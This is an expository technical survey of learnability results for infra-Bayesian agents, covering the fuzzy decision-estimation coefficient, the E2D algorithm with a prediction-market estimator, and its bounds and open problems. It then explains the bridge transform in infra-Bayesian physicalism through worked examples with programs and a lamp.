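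Every subset of a learnable class is learnable, and a countable class is learnable exactly when all its finite subsets are, so it would be enough to solve the problem for finite classes. Checking pairs of hypotheses is not enough. Suppose there are three doors and three hypotheses, each of which sends the agent to hell through a different door and to heaven through the other two. Any two of these hypotheses are learnable together, since the agent can take the door that is safe under both. With all three, the probabilities of choosing each door add up to 1, so the agent has a regret of at least 1/3 on one of them. The same construction works with any number of doors, even if the agent has only two actions, since it can choose a door by making several moves in a row. Checking only subsets of some fixed size therefore can't settle whether a class is learnable.

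## Does one number decide learnability when decisions repeat?

When every round starts afresh, the agent cannot fall into a trap, but it still has to find out which hypotheses are true without losing too much reward in the process. Appel and Kosoy measure this difficulty with a single number, the decision-estimation coefficient, and state that their bounds fully characterize which classes are learnable at a power-law rate. That holds for classes whose hypotheses the agent can estimate reasonably fast. For other classes, the coefficient can be tiny even when no algorithm can learn the class.

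The setting is the earlier one with $T$ separate rounds, in which the environment may respond to everything that has happened so far. Appel and Kosoy call a class $\mathcal{H}$ learnable if there are an algorithm $\pi$, which may depend on $T$, and an exponent $q<1$ such that

$$\max_{M\in\mathcal{H}}\mathrm{REG}(\pi,M,T) = O(T^q).$$

This definition is stricter than the one for a single long life. Average regret must shrink like a power of $T$, so $1/\log T$ is too slow, and one bound must cover every hypothesis at once. Some classes are therefore learnable in the earlier sense but not in this one. For example, suppose a prize lies in one of infinitely many boxes and stays there. In each round the agent opens a box and earns 1 if the prize is inside. An agent that opens the boxes in order finds the prize in box $i$ after $i$ rounds, so its average regret vanishes on each hypothesis. But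 for any $T$, its regret is $T$ if the prize is in a box after the first $T$.

With finitely many actions, every class is learnable. The best action for a true hypothesis guarantees the maximin value in every round, so the agent can run Exp3 on the actions and ignore the hypotheses. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) mentions this reduction. The regret over $T$ rounds is then at most $\sqrt{2T|\mathcal{A}|\ln|\mathcal{A}|}$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. So a theory of learnability is only needed when there are infinitely many actions, or too many to try. The second case is common, because an action can be a policy for a whole episode. With ten states, two moves and twenty steps, there are $2^{200}$ deterministic policies.

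### Building the coefficient

*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) introduced the coefficient for ordinary hypotheses, which give one distribution over outcomes for each action. A good action should either earn close to the best possible reward or help to tell the hypotheses apart. Suppose the agent's belief $\bar M$ predicts the outcome of each action, and the agent draws its action from a distribution $p$. Some hypotheses are so close to $\bar M$ that actions drawn from $p$ will hardly reveal a difference. The coefficient is the largest regret the agent risks under those hypotheses when it chooses $p$ to minimize that regret.

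Closeness here means Hellinger distance. For two distributions over a finite set of outcomes,

$$D_H^2(\mu,\nu) = 1-\sum_o\sqrt{\mu(o)\,\nu(o)},$$

which is 0 if they are equal and 1 if no outcome is possible under both. Telling two distributions apart takes roughly $1/D_H^2$ samples. For a fair coin and one that lands heads 60% of the time, $D_H^2$ is about 0.005, so it takes around 200 flips.

For credal sets, Appel and Kosoy use a one-sided distance:

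$$D_H(\Psi\to\Phi) = \max_{\mu\in\Psi}\min_{\nu\in\Phi}D_H(\mu,\nu).$$

This distance is zero when $\Psi$ lies inside $\Phi$. For example, if $\Psi$ allows a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.5, and $\Phi$ allows 0.4 to 0.7, then $D_H(\Psi\to\Phi)=0$. But $D_H(\Phi\to\Psi)$ is about 0.15, because $\Phi$ allows a 70% chance of heads and $\Psi$ allows at most 50%. A hypothesis is a near-mimic of the belief if the expected value of $D_H^2(\bar M(a)\to M(a))$ is at most $\varepsilon^2$ when $a$ is drawn from $p$.

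Let $f_M(a)$ be the worst-case expected reward of action $a$ under $M$, so that $V(M)=\max_a f_M(a)$. For ordinary hypotheses, *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and Han, 2023) uses a version of the coefficient with a sharp cutoff. This version is the minimum, over distributions $p$ on actions, of the largest regret $V(M)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}[f_M(a)]$ on any near-mimic $M$.

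Appel and Kosoy could not simply carry this over. With credal sets, $f_M(a)$ is only a lower bound on what the agent will earn, so they replace it with $f_{\bar M}(a)$, the reward that the belief predicts. The algorithm that goes with the sharp cutoff also gave them no guarantee for hypotheses just outside it. They therefore let a hypothesis count in part, by using a *sub-probability distribution* $\mu$, which assigns weights with a total of at most 1 to the hypotheses. The result is the *fuzzy* decision-estimation coefficient:

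$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{H},\bar M)=\min_{p\in\Delta\mathcal{A}}\ \max_{\mu\in\Delta^s\mathcal{H}}\left\{\mathbb{E}_{\mu,p}\big[V(M)-f_{\bar M}(a)\big]\ :\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu,p}\big[D_H^2(\bar M(a)\to M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\right\}.$$

Here $\Delta\mathcal{A}$ is the set of distributions over actions and $\Delta^s\mathcal{H}$ is the set of sub-probability distributions over hypotheses. A hypothesis at an expected squared distance of $2\varepsilon^2$ can have weight at most 1/2, so at most half of its regret counts.

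For example, suppose an agent bets on heads or tails and has two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is at least 0.6 and that it is at most 0.4. An agent that knows which is true can guarantee an expected reward of 0.6. If the agent believes the coin is fair, it expects 0.5 from any bet, which is 0.1 less. Both hypotheses are at a squared distance of about 0.005 from this belief. For $\varepsilon=0.05$, $\varepsilon^2=0.0025$, so the total weight on the two hypotheses can be just under 1/2, and the coefficient at this belief is about 0.049. With a sharp cutoff, the coefficient would be zero because neither hypothesis is a near-mimic.

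There is an equivalent form in which the agent trades regret against information at a rate $\gamma$. If $\mathcal{H}$ is compact,

$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{H},\bar M)=\min_{\gamma\ge0}\Big(\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{dec}^o_\gamma(\mathcal{H},\bar M)\big)+\gamma\varepsilon^2\Big),$$

where $\mathrm{dec}^o_\gamma$ is the minimum over $p$ of the largest value, over all hypotheses, of the regret minus $\gamma$ times the expected squared distance. It follows that the coefficient can't shrink faster than $\varepsilon^2$, unless it is zero.

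The coefficient of the class, $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{H})$, is the maximum over all beliefs. Appel and Kosoy prove that also allowing set-valued beliefs never increases this maximum. An agent can therefore use ordinary probabilities as its running belief, even though its hypotheses are credal sets.

### From estimates to decisions

The algorithm that uses the coefficient is called Estimations to Decisions, or E2D. It relies on a separate estimator, which turns the history into a belief $\hat M_t$ at the start of each round. The estimator needs two guarantees, each of which must hold with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every true hypothesis $M$, whatever policy the agent follows:

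- *Inaccuracy* is the sum over all rounds of the expected squared distance $D_H^2(\hat M_t(a)\to M(a))$. It must be at most $\beta(T,\delta)$.
- *Optimism* is the sum over all rounds of the predicted reward minus the expected reward in the real environment. It must be at most $\alpha(T,\delta)$.

An accurate estimator can be very optimistic with credal sets, which is impossible with ordinary hypotheses. Suppose the true hypothesis guarantees a reward of 0.7 from one action and allows any reward from another. An estimator could keep predicting 0.9 for the second action while the action's reward is 0 every time, and its inaccuracy would still be zero. An agent that trusted it would never go back to the first action. Appel and Kosoy warn that the optimism of an estimator that just averages past outcomes may grow linearly with $T$.

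E2D sets $\varepsilon^2=\beta(T,\delta)/T$ and repeats four steps:

1. Get the belief $\hat M_t$ from the estimator.
2. Find the distribution $p_t$ that achieves the minimum in the coefficient for this belief, counting only the hypotheses that are still in play.
3. Draw an action from $p_t$ and observe the outcome.
4. Discard every hypothesis whose total expected squared distance from the beliefs so far exceeds $\beta(T,\delta)$.

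Appel and Kosoy prove that the regret on every hypothesis $M$ in the class satisfies

$$\mathrm{REG}(\mathrm{E2D},M,T)\le 2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{H})+\alpha(T,\delta)+2T\delta.$$

The proof assumes that both guarantees hold and E2D never discards the true hypothesis $M$, which happens with probability at least $1-2\delta$. The bound's last term covers the other cases. Each round's regret is the maximin value minus the predicted reward, plus the predicted reward minus the real one. The second part adds up to at most $\alpha$ over all rounds. For the first part, let $D_t^2$ be the expected squared distance between the belief and $M$ in round $t$. In the coefficient, $M$ can have weight 1 if $D_t^2\le\varepsilon^2$, and $\varepsilon^2/D_t^2$ otherwise. The first part times this weight is at most $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{H})$, so the first part is at most $(1+D_t^2/\varepsilon^2)\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{H})$.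 The $D_t^2$ add up to at most $\beta=T\varepsilon^2$, so the first part adds up to at most $2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{H})$.

The fuzzy weights help here. A round in which the belief is far from the truth may add a lot of regret, but it also draws on a fixed budget of inaccuracy.

### A prediction market as estimator

Appel and Kosoy's estimator, the *robust universal estimator*, imitates a prediction market. There is one bettor for each hypothesis, and each has some wealth. A pessimist bets that rewards will be lower than predicted. The market's prediction for an action $a$ is the distribution $\mu$ that minimizes

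$$\sum_{M\in\mathcal{H}} w_M\cdot 2D_H^2(\mu\to M(a)) \;+\; w_{\mathrm{pess}}\cdot\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\mu}[r(a,o)],$$

where the $w$ are the bettors' current shares of the wealth and $\eta=\sqrt{\ln 2/T}$ for $T\ge3$. (A further bettor with a tiny share always backs the uniform distribution, which keeps every predicted probability above zero.)

After outcome $o$, the wealth of the bettor for $M$ is multiplied by

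$$\sqrt{\frac{\nu(o)}{\hat M_t(a)(o)}}+D_H^2(\hat M_t(a)\to M(a)),$$

where $\nu$ is the member of $M(a)$ closest to the market's prediction. If the prediction already lies in $M(a)$, this factor is 1, so the bettor makes no bet. The pessimist's wealth is multiplied by 1 plus $\eta$ times the predicted reward minus the actual reward. Because the prediction minimizes the sum above, the gains and losses cancel whatever the outcome, and total wealth stays the same.

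Suppose the hypothesis is that the chance of heads is at least 0.6, and the market predicts 0.5. The bettor's wealth grows by about 10% on heads and shrinks by about 10% on tails. If the real chance is 0.6, the logarithm of the bettor's wealth grows by about 0.015 per round on average. With a thousand hypotheses, the bettor starts with 1/2,000 of the wealth. If the market kept predicting 0.5, the bettor would typically own more than all the money in the market after about 500 rounds, which is impossible. So the market's prediction has to move toward the hypothesis before then.

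In general, the bettor for a true hypothesis profits whenever the prediction lies outside its credal set, and it can multiply its initial wealth by at most $2|\mathcal{H}|$. This limits how often and by how much the market can be wrong. The pessimist starts with about half the wealth, so it can at most double it, which limits optimism in the same way. Appel and Kosoy obtain

$$\beta(T,\delta)\le\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta},\qquad \alpha(T,\delta)\le\sqrt{T}\left(2\sqrt{\ln2}+\sqrt{2\ln\tfrac1\delta}\right).$$

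The bound on inaccuracy is close to the one for Bayesian updating with ordinary hypotheses. Suppose there are a thousand hypotheses, the coefficient equals $\varepsilon$, and the agent plays a million rounds with $\delta=10^{-6}$. Then E2D's average regret is at most about 0.016. With a million hypotheses, the bound rises to 0.018. If the agent runs Exp3 with one arm for each hypothesis, the bound is 0.12 for a thousand hypotheses and useless for a million.

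The April 2025 post *new paper infra bayesian decision estimation theory*, which announced the paper, connects it to Garrabrant induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements through a market that no trader can exploit indefinitely. In the comments, Kosoy explained that the pessimist only keeps predictions from being too optimistic about the real environment. The market does not assume that the unobserved parts of the world are adversarial to the agent, as one reader had thought. Worst-case reasoning enters through the benchmark $V(M)$.

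Infinite classes need one more step. The *covering number* $\mathcal{N}(\mathcal{H},\rho)$ is the smallest number of hypotheses in $\mathcal{H}$ such that every other one is within Hellinger distance $\rho$ of one of them for every action. (The distance here is the larger of the two one-sided distances.) Appel and Kosoy enlarge each of these hypotheses to include all distributions within $\rho$ of it, and run the market on the enlarged ones. If some hypothesis in $\mathcal{H}$ is true, the enlarged version of its neighbor is true as well, although less informative. When the set of outcomes is finite, this gives

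$$\beta(T,\delta)\le\min_{\rho>0}\left(2\ln\frac{2\,\mathcal{N}(\mathcal{H},\rho)}{\delta}+8T\rho^2\right).$$

For a class with $d$ parameters, the covering number typically grows like $\rho^{-d}$, and $\beta$ is then of order $d\log T$. For much larger classes, where the logarithm of the covering number grows like $\rho^{-k}$, choosing $\rho=T^{-1/(k+2)}$ makes $\beta$ of order $T^{k/(k+2)}$, which is sublinear in $T$ for every $k$.

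### The lower bound and the gap

If the coefficient is at most of order $\varepsilon^k$ and $\beta$ grows only logarithmically, E2D has a regret of about $T^{1-k/2}$, or $\sqrt T$ if that is larger. To show that a slowly shrinking coefficient makes regret unavoidable, Appel and Kosoy choose the belief $\bar M$ for which the coefficient is largest. For each hypothesis $M$, they consider an environment that always follows the member of $M(a)$ closest to $\bar M(a)$. If the distances are small enough, the agent can't tell this environment from $\bar M$ within $T$ rounds, so it behaves as if $\bar M$ were true and falls short of $V(M)$ on some hypothesis.

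This needs a total squared distance well below 1, so about $1/T$ per round. With a sharp cutoff, setting $\varepsilon$ near $1/\sqrt T$ would ensure it. But under the fuzzy coefficient, a hypothesis with weight $\lambda$ can be at a squared distance of $\varepsilon^2/\lambda$, and if $\lambda$ is small the agent may notice the difference. Appel and Kosoy rule this out by evaluating the coefficient at a much smaller $\varepsilon$. If $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{H})/\varepsilon^p$ tends to infinity as $\varepsilon\to0$ for some $p$ between 0 and 1, then every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least order

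$$T\cdot\mathrm{dec}_{\varepsilon'}(\mathcal{H}),\qquad \varepsilon'=\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{T\ln T}}\right)^{1/(1-p)}.$$

Their comparison of the two bounds, leaving out estimation costs and logarithmic factors, is as follows:

| Coefficient shrinks like | Regret of E2D at most | Regret of any algorithm at least |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | $T^{1/2}$ | no bound |
| $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
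| $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ | $T^{5/6}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |

For a coefficient of order $\varepsilon^k$, the exponent of $T$ is $1-\frac{k}{2}$ in the upper bound and $1-\frac{k}{2(1-k)}$ in the lower bound. The lower bound only gets arbitrarily close to its exponent, because $p$ must be larger than $k$. The exponents differ by $\frac{k^2}{2(1-k)}$, so the bounds nearly agree for hard classes, where $k$ is small. For $k=1/10$ they are 0.95 and about 0.944. For easy classes, where $k$ is larger, the lower bound is of little use, and from $k=2/3$ it doesn't grow with $T$.

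The gap is much smaller for ordinary hypotheses, where the upper and lower bounds have the same form and differ mainly in whether $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{\beta/T}$ or $\sqrt{1/T}$.

### Is a small coefficient enough?

Appel and Kosoy base their claim about power-law learnability on two corollaries. If the coefficient is at most of order $\varepsilon^k$ for some $k>0$, and there is an estimator whose inaccuracy and optimism grow like powers of $T$ below 1, then the class is learnable. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, the class is not learnable. The proof of the lower bound also covers coefficients that shrink quickly over some ranges of $\varepsilon$ and hardly at all over others. It works for each $T$ separately, so slow decay at arbitrarily small values of $\varepsilon$ is enough to rule out a power-law bound. The coefficient therefore determines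 whether a class is learnable, provided the class has a suitable estimator.

We can't simply drop the condition about the estimator. Suppose again that a prize lies in one of $N$ boxes and stays there. In each round the agent can either open a box, which pays 1 if the prize is inside, or ask whether the prize is in a chosen set of boxes, which pays nothing. There is one hypothesis for each box.

Any two hypotheses disagree on half of all possible questions, so at most one can be close to the agent's belief about a randomly chosen question. If one is close and the belief gives its box at least an even chance of paying, the agent opens that box. If the belief gives the box a lower chance, the agent opens it half the time and asks random questions the other half. If no hypothesis is close, the agent only asks random questions. Checking these cases shows that the coefficient is at most $16\varepsilon^2$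 for every $N$, and no coefficient can shrink at a faster rate.

But finding the prize takes about $\log_2 N$ questions. In the bound for E2D, this logarithmic dependence on $N$ comes from the estimator, since $2T\cdot16\varepsilon^2=32\beta=32\ln(2N/\delta)$. With infinitely many boxes, the coefficient is still at most $16\varepsilon^2$, but the class is not learnable. $T$ rounds allow at most $2^T$ sequences of answers, so a deterministic agent can open at most $T\cdot2^T$ different boxes across all of them. If the prize is placed at random among many more boxes than that, the agent will almost certainly miss it, and its regret is close to $T$. Randomizing doesn't help, because a randomized agent is a mixture of deterministic ones.

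These are ordinary hypotheses, so the problem arises even without credal sets. In the learnability theorem of Foster, Kakade and colleagues, likewise, a power-law coefficient is necessary for any class but known to be sufficient only for convex classes with sublinear estimation error. Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction*, trace the gap to the method of proof, which compares hypotheses essentially two at a time and so leaves out the rounds needed to pick one out of many. For linear bandits in $d$ dimensions, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward takes about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. The coefficient accounts for $d/\varepsilon^2$ of this, and estimation for the other factor of $d$.

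### Is estimation necessary?

A class can also be learnable even though no estimator works for it. Suppose one action gives reward 1 under every hypothesis. Infinitely many other actions give reward 0 and each reveal a fixed bit, and the class contains a hypothesis for every assignment of bits to these actions. An agent that always takes the rewarding action has no regret. But an estimator's guarantee must hold whatever the agent does, and if the agent tries a new action in every round, the estimator has no way to predict the next bit. The average squared distance is then at least 0.29 per round, so inaccuracy grows linearly.

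The remedy here is to assume only that the good action gives a reward of 1 and that anything may follow from the others. This cruder hypothesis is true whenever one of the original hypotheses is, has the same maximin value, and leaves nothing to estimate. For robust Markov decision processes, where the full class is infinite-dimensional, Appel and Kosoy similarly replace each hypothesis with a simpler one that is true whenever the original is. They show that low regret on the replacement implies low regret on the original. But there is no general method for finding such replacements.

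Another approach is to ask how hard it is to guess a good action blindly. Hanneke and Wang (2024), in *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Stochastic Noisy Bandits*, study ordinary bandits in which the average rewards follow one of a known set of functions and the noise can be anything. They show that a quantity they call the generalized maximin volume decides which of these sets are learnable. In the notation used here, it is

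$$\mathrm{vol}_\alpha(\mathcal{H})=\sup_{p\in\Delta\mathcal{A}}\ \inf_{M\in\mathcal{H}}\ \Pr_{a\sim p}\big[V(M)-f_M(a)\le\alpha\big].$$

This is the chance that an action drawn from $p$ is within $\alpha$ of the best under the least favorable hypothesis, with $p$ chosen to maximize that chance.

Their argument also works for credal sets if there are finitely many outcomes. Suppose first that the volume is positive for every $\alpha>0$. The agent draws about $\frac{1}{\mathrm{vol}_\alpha}\ln\frac1\delta$ actions from the best $p$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, one of them guarantees at least $V(M)-\alpha$ in every round. The agent then runs Exp3 on these actions, without an estimator. If $\alpha$ and $\delta$ shrink slowly enough as $T$ grows, the average regret tends to zero at the same rate for all hypotheses.

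Conversely, suppose some algorithm achieves an average regret of $\alpha/2$ within $T$ rounds on every hypothesis. Then in a randomly chosen round, its action is within $\alpha$ of the best with probability at least 1/2, even if the environment always follows the worst member of the credal set. If we instead feed the algorithm outcomes chosen uniformly at random from the set $\mathcal{O}$ of outcomes, they match what the environment would have produced with probability at least $|\mathcal{O}|^{-T}$. This way of picking an action uses no information about the environment, and the action is within $\alpha$ of the best with probability at least $\frac12|\mathcal{O}|^{-T}$, so the volume is positive.

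For finitely many outcomes, the volume alone decides whether uniformly sublinear regret is possible, and it involves neither the coefficient nor an estimator. It is zero for the infinite set of boxes and 1 for the class with unpredictable bits, which gives the right answer in both cases. But the volume is a poor guide to how long learning takes. With $N$ boxes it is $1/N$, whether or not the agent can ask questions, yet the agent needs about $N$ rounds to find the prize without questions and about $\log_2N$ with them. Hanneke and Wang show that the number of rounds can lie anywhere between these extremes for the same volume.

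The volume therefore doesn't settle whether a class is learnable at a power-law rate. If $\mathrm{vol}_\alpha$ is at least of order $\alpha^d$ for some $d$, the sampling method has a regret of about $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$, which is a power law. In the other direction, the argument with random outcomes only shows that if the class is learnable at a power-law rate, then $\ln(1/\mathrm{vol}_\alpha)$ is bounded by a power of $1/\alpha$. There is an exponential gap between the sufficient condition and this necessary one.

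The criterion fails when there are infinitely many outcomes, because a single outcome could reveal the number of the right box. No simple criterion can cover every class in that case. Hanneke and Wang cite an earlier result that, for some classes of ordinary bandits, the standard axioms of set theory don't determine whether the class is learnable.

### What remains open

Suppose that $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{H})$ is of order $\varepsilon^k$ with $0<k\le1$, and that $\mathcal{H}$ has an estimator with logarithmic inaccuracy and with optimism of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. It is an open question whether the best possible worst-case regret is then always $T^{1-k/2}$, up to factors smaller than any power of $T$. A proof would need a lower bound that deals with distant hypotheses of small weight without moving to a smaller $\varepsilon$. A counterexample would be a class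 that some algorithm learns with regret growing more slowly than this rate. The fuzzy coefficient would then be the wrong measure of difficulty, and the task would be to find a smaller coefficient that still gives an upper bound on regret.

The condition about the estimator isn't necessary, so the other question is what should replace it. For ordinary hypotheses, Chen and colleagues combine the coefficient with a *fractional covering number*, which is essentially $1/\mathrm{vol}_\alpha$. When the class is convex, this closes the gap between the bounds up to polynomial factors. For credal sets, suppose that the set of outcomes is finite and that $\mathcal{H}$ contains every mixture of its members. Is $\mathcal{H}$ learnable at a power-law rate whenever $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\mathcal{H})=O(\varepsilon^k)$ for some $k>0$ and $\ln(1/\mathrm{vol}_\alpha(\mathcal{H}))=O(\alpha^{-c})$ for some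 $c$? Both conditions are necessary, so a positive answer would characterize power-law learnability for these classes without involving an estimator.

Both questions still appear to be open. *Decision Making in Hybrid Environments* (2025), which came out shortly before Appel and Kosoy announced their paper, extends the coefficient to problems with fixed dynamics and adversarial rewards. Its method lets the agent estimate groups of models and policies instead of single models, which makes estimation easier but can make decisions harder. A better condition would have to capture this trade-off, but the paper's hypotheses are not general credal sets.

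Kosoy and Pathak study computing time, which the coefficient doesn't measure. E2D has to solve a minimax problem over all actions and hypotheses in every round, and the market needs a bettor for each hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time algorithm for a class of linear problems and prove that several slight generalizations are NP-hard. In all of these generalizations, finding the best action is already hard when the hypothesis is known. But they also construct a class where finding that action is easy and learning is still computationally hard. They leave open whether their techniques could give efficient algorithms in Appel and Kosoy's general setting.

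## How does a physicalist agent tell which computations the universe runs?

The agents in the previous sections have hypotheses about what may follow each of their actions. A physicalist hypothesis instead describes a universe without singling out the agent, so the agent has to find itself there by working out which programs the universe runs and whether its own source code is among them.

In the 2022 interview with Filan, Kosoy gave an informal criterion that compares what the physical world would be like if a program's unknown output were 0 and if it were 1. If the two worlds look completely different, the universe runs the program, and if they look the same, there is no reason to think that it does. In intermediate cases, the two outputs give overlapping probability distributions over physical states, and the size of the overlap determines the probability that the program runs. The bridge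 transform turns this criterion into a formal definition.

### Computational universes and physical states

We start with a finite set $R$ of programs and a finite set $\Sigma$ of possible outputs. A *computational universe* $y$ assigns an output to every program in $R$, and $\Gamma=\Sigma^R$ is the set of all these assignments. For two programs A and B that each output 0 or 1, $\Gamma$ has four members, 00, 01, 10 and 11, where the first digit is A's output. If both programs halt, only one of the four is mathematically correct. But an agent with limited computing power may not know which, so it has to consider all four.

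Some programs never halt, and no algorithm can identify all of them. Kosoy and Appel handle this by letting every computational universe assign an output to every program. The agent will never see evidence about the supposed output of a program that never halts, so it stays uncertain about that output, which does no harm.

The second ingredient is a finite set $\Phi$ of physical states. A state is usually a whole history of the universe, such as one way for a cellular automaton to evolve over $T$ steps. Each hypothesis has its own $\Phi$, so one hypothesis can be about atoms and another about tables and chairs. The theory needs no further structure on $\Phi$.

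A *physicalist hypothesis* consists of a set $\Phi$ and an ultracontribution $\Theta$ on $\Gamma\times\Phi$ that contains at least one full probability distribution. It is a joint belief about computations and physics, and the connection between them is essential. Before you run a program on your computer, you know neither its output nor the number that will appear on the screen, but you expect them to match. $\Theta$ therefore gives no weight to pairs in which they differ.

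Filan asked whether someone has to specify in advance which physical situations count as which programs. Kosoy answered that the agent starts with a broad prior that favors simple hypotheses. The hypotheses differ in how they connect programs to physics, and some don't connect them at all. The agent then has to narrow them down using its evidence.

### Manifest facts

The *manifest facts* are a set $\alpha\subseteq\Gamma$ of computational universes that the physical world does not tell apart. With the two programs A and B, there are cases like these:

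| Manifest facts $\alpha$ | What they mean |
|---|---|
| {00, 01, 10, 11} | neither program runs |
| {00, 01} | A runs and outputs 0, B does not run |
| {00} | both run and output 0 |
| {00, 11} | the world depends on whether the outputs are equal, but on neither output separately |
| {00, 01, 10} | the world only rules out that both outputs are 1 |

A smaller set means more computation takes place. The last two rows show why a list of running programs would not be enough. Kosoy and Appel call a case like {00, 11} entanglement between computations. A single program with more than two possible outputs can also run partially, if $\alpha$ rules out some outputs but leaves more than one.

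"Running" is meant broadly here. Any physical process that depends on a computation's answer counts as running it, whether or not a processor executes the code. *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* gives the example of multiplying 7 by 9. Suppose $\alpha$ contains one computational universe where the answer is 16 and another where it is 42. Then nothing in the physical world can depend on which is right, so nobody has ever entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator, worked it out in their head, or arranged 63 things in a 7-by-9 grid.

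### The bridge transform

Write $2^\Gamma$ for the set of all subsets of $\Gamma$, and let $\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma$ be the set of pairs $(y,\alpha)$ with $y\in\alpha$. The bridge transform takes a hypothesis $\Theta$ on $\Gamma\times\Phi$ and adds the manifest facts. Its result, $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$, is the set of all contributions $\theta$ on $\Gamma\times2^\Gamma\times\Phi$ that satisfy two conditions:

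1. $\mathrm{supp}\,\theta\subseteq\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma\times\Phi$.
2. For every function $s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$, $\ \mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\big(\chi_{\mathrm{el}\,\Gamma\times\Phi}\cdot(s\times\mathrm{id})_*\theta\big)\in\Theta$.

Here $\mathrm{supp}\,\theta$ is the set of triples $(y,\alpha,x)$ with positive weight. The first condition rules out false manifest facts. For example, it excludes $(11,\{00,01\},x)$ because A outputs 1 in the computational universe 11, while the manifest facts require it to output 0.

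The formula in the second condition first moves the weight on each triple $(y,\alpha,x)$ to $(s(y),\alpha,x)$, changing only the computational universe. It then deletes any weight that is now on a triple where $s(y)$ is not in $\alpha$. Finally, it sums the weights over $\alpha$ for each pair of a computational universe and a physical state. The result must belong to the original hypothesis.

This condition forbids $\alpha$ from being too large. If the physical world doesn't distinguish $y$ from $y'$, we should be able to replace one with the other and get a result the hypothesis still allows. When a contribution puts all its weight on a single triple $(y,\alpha,x)$, the condition requires the hypothesis to allow the pair $(y',x)$ with probability 1 for every $y'$ in $\alpha$.

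Suppose a screen displays the output of program A, and $\Theta$ contains every contribution that gives no weight to a wrong display. If the screen shows 0, $\alpha$ can be {00, 01}, because B's output could be either. But $\alpha$ can't be {00, 10}, because if $s$ sends everything to 10, A outputs 1 while the screen shows 0, which $\Theta$ excludes. So A must run, and B may run too, since {00} also passes the test.

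With four computational universes, there are already $4^4=256$ functions $s$ to check. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* restates the second condition as a family of inequalities, which are easier to work with. For every $s$ and every function $g:\Gamma\times\Phi\to[0,1]$,

$$\sum_{(y,\alpha,x)\,:\,s(y)\in\alpha}\theta(y,\alpha,x)\,g(s(y),x)\ \le\ \Theta(g),$$

where $\Theta(g)$ is the greatest expectation of $g$ over the hypothesis, as before. The same proofs show that if we take a member of $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$, move its weight with some $s$ and delete what falls outside $\alpha$, we get another member. So if the transform allows a program to output 0 without running, it also allows the program to output 1 without running, and with the same probability. The agent can't be sure of a program's output and also hold that the program may not be running.

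According to Kosoy and Appel, this intuitive reading did not originally lead them to the definition, and the definition's justification comes mostly from its mathematical properties. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the transform to an agent in a quantum environment, describes the use of every possible $s$ as not yet fully principled. Each member of $\Gamma$ assigns outputs to programs, and an arbitrary function on $\Gamma$ ignores that structure. The results about quantum mechanics mainly require that $s$ can map any computational universe to any other, so they might still hold if the definition changed.

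### One program

In a simple example, a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp is either red or green. The lamp is red with probability 0.8 if the output is 0, and with probability 0.5 if the output is 1. The hypothesis does not constrain the output, so $\Theta$ contains a distribution for every probability of output 0, along with all smaller contributions.

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which here is $(0.3+0.3)/2=0.3$. The program does not run if $\alpha=\{0,1\}$, and the upper probability of this event is the largest probability that any member of $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ gives it. Kosoy and Appel prove that for one program with two possible outputs and a hypothesis of this form, this upper probability is 1 minus the total variation distance, or 0.7.

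The proof constructs a member that reaches this value. With these numbers, it is:

| Output $y$ | Manifest facts $\alpha$ | Lamp | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0, 1} | red | 0.5 |
| 0 | {0, 1} | green | 0.2 |
| 0 | {0} | red | 0.3 |

Each of the first two weights is the smaller of the two distributions' probabilities for that color. If $s$ leaves output 0 alone, red has weight 0.8 and green has weight 0.2, exactly as the hypothesis requires for that output. If $s$ changes 0 to 1, the last row disappears because 1 is not in {0}, which leaves output 1 with weight 0.5 on red and 0.2 on green. Both are at most the 0.5 that the hypothesis gives each color, so the result is a smaller contribution that also belongs to $\Theta$.

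No member can put more than 0.7 of its weight on $\alpha=\{0,1\}$. If $s$ sends both outputs to 1, all the weight on $\alpha=\{0,1\}$ with a red lamp moves to the pair of output 1 and a red lamp. No member of $\Theta$ gives that pair more than 0.5, so the weight with a red lamp is at most 0.5. Sending both outputs to 0 similarly limits the weight with a green lamp to 0.2, and the two limits add up to 0.7.

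We can also get 0.3 by simulating the lamp. With probability 0.7, the simulator ignores the program and picks red with probability 5/7 and green with probability 2/7. With probability 0.3, it runs the program and shows red if the output is 0 and green if it is 1. This reproduces both distributions exactly. Kosoy and Appel show that no such simulation can run the program with a probability below the total variation distance, so 0.3 is the minimum.

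The upper probability that the program doesn't run would be 1 if the lamp behaved identically for both outputs, and 0 if it were always red for 0 and always green for 1. In the second case, the program would certainly run.

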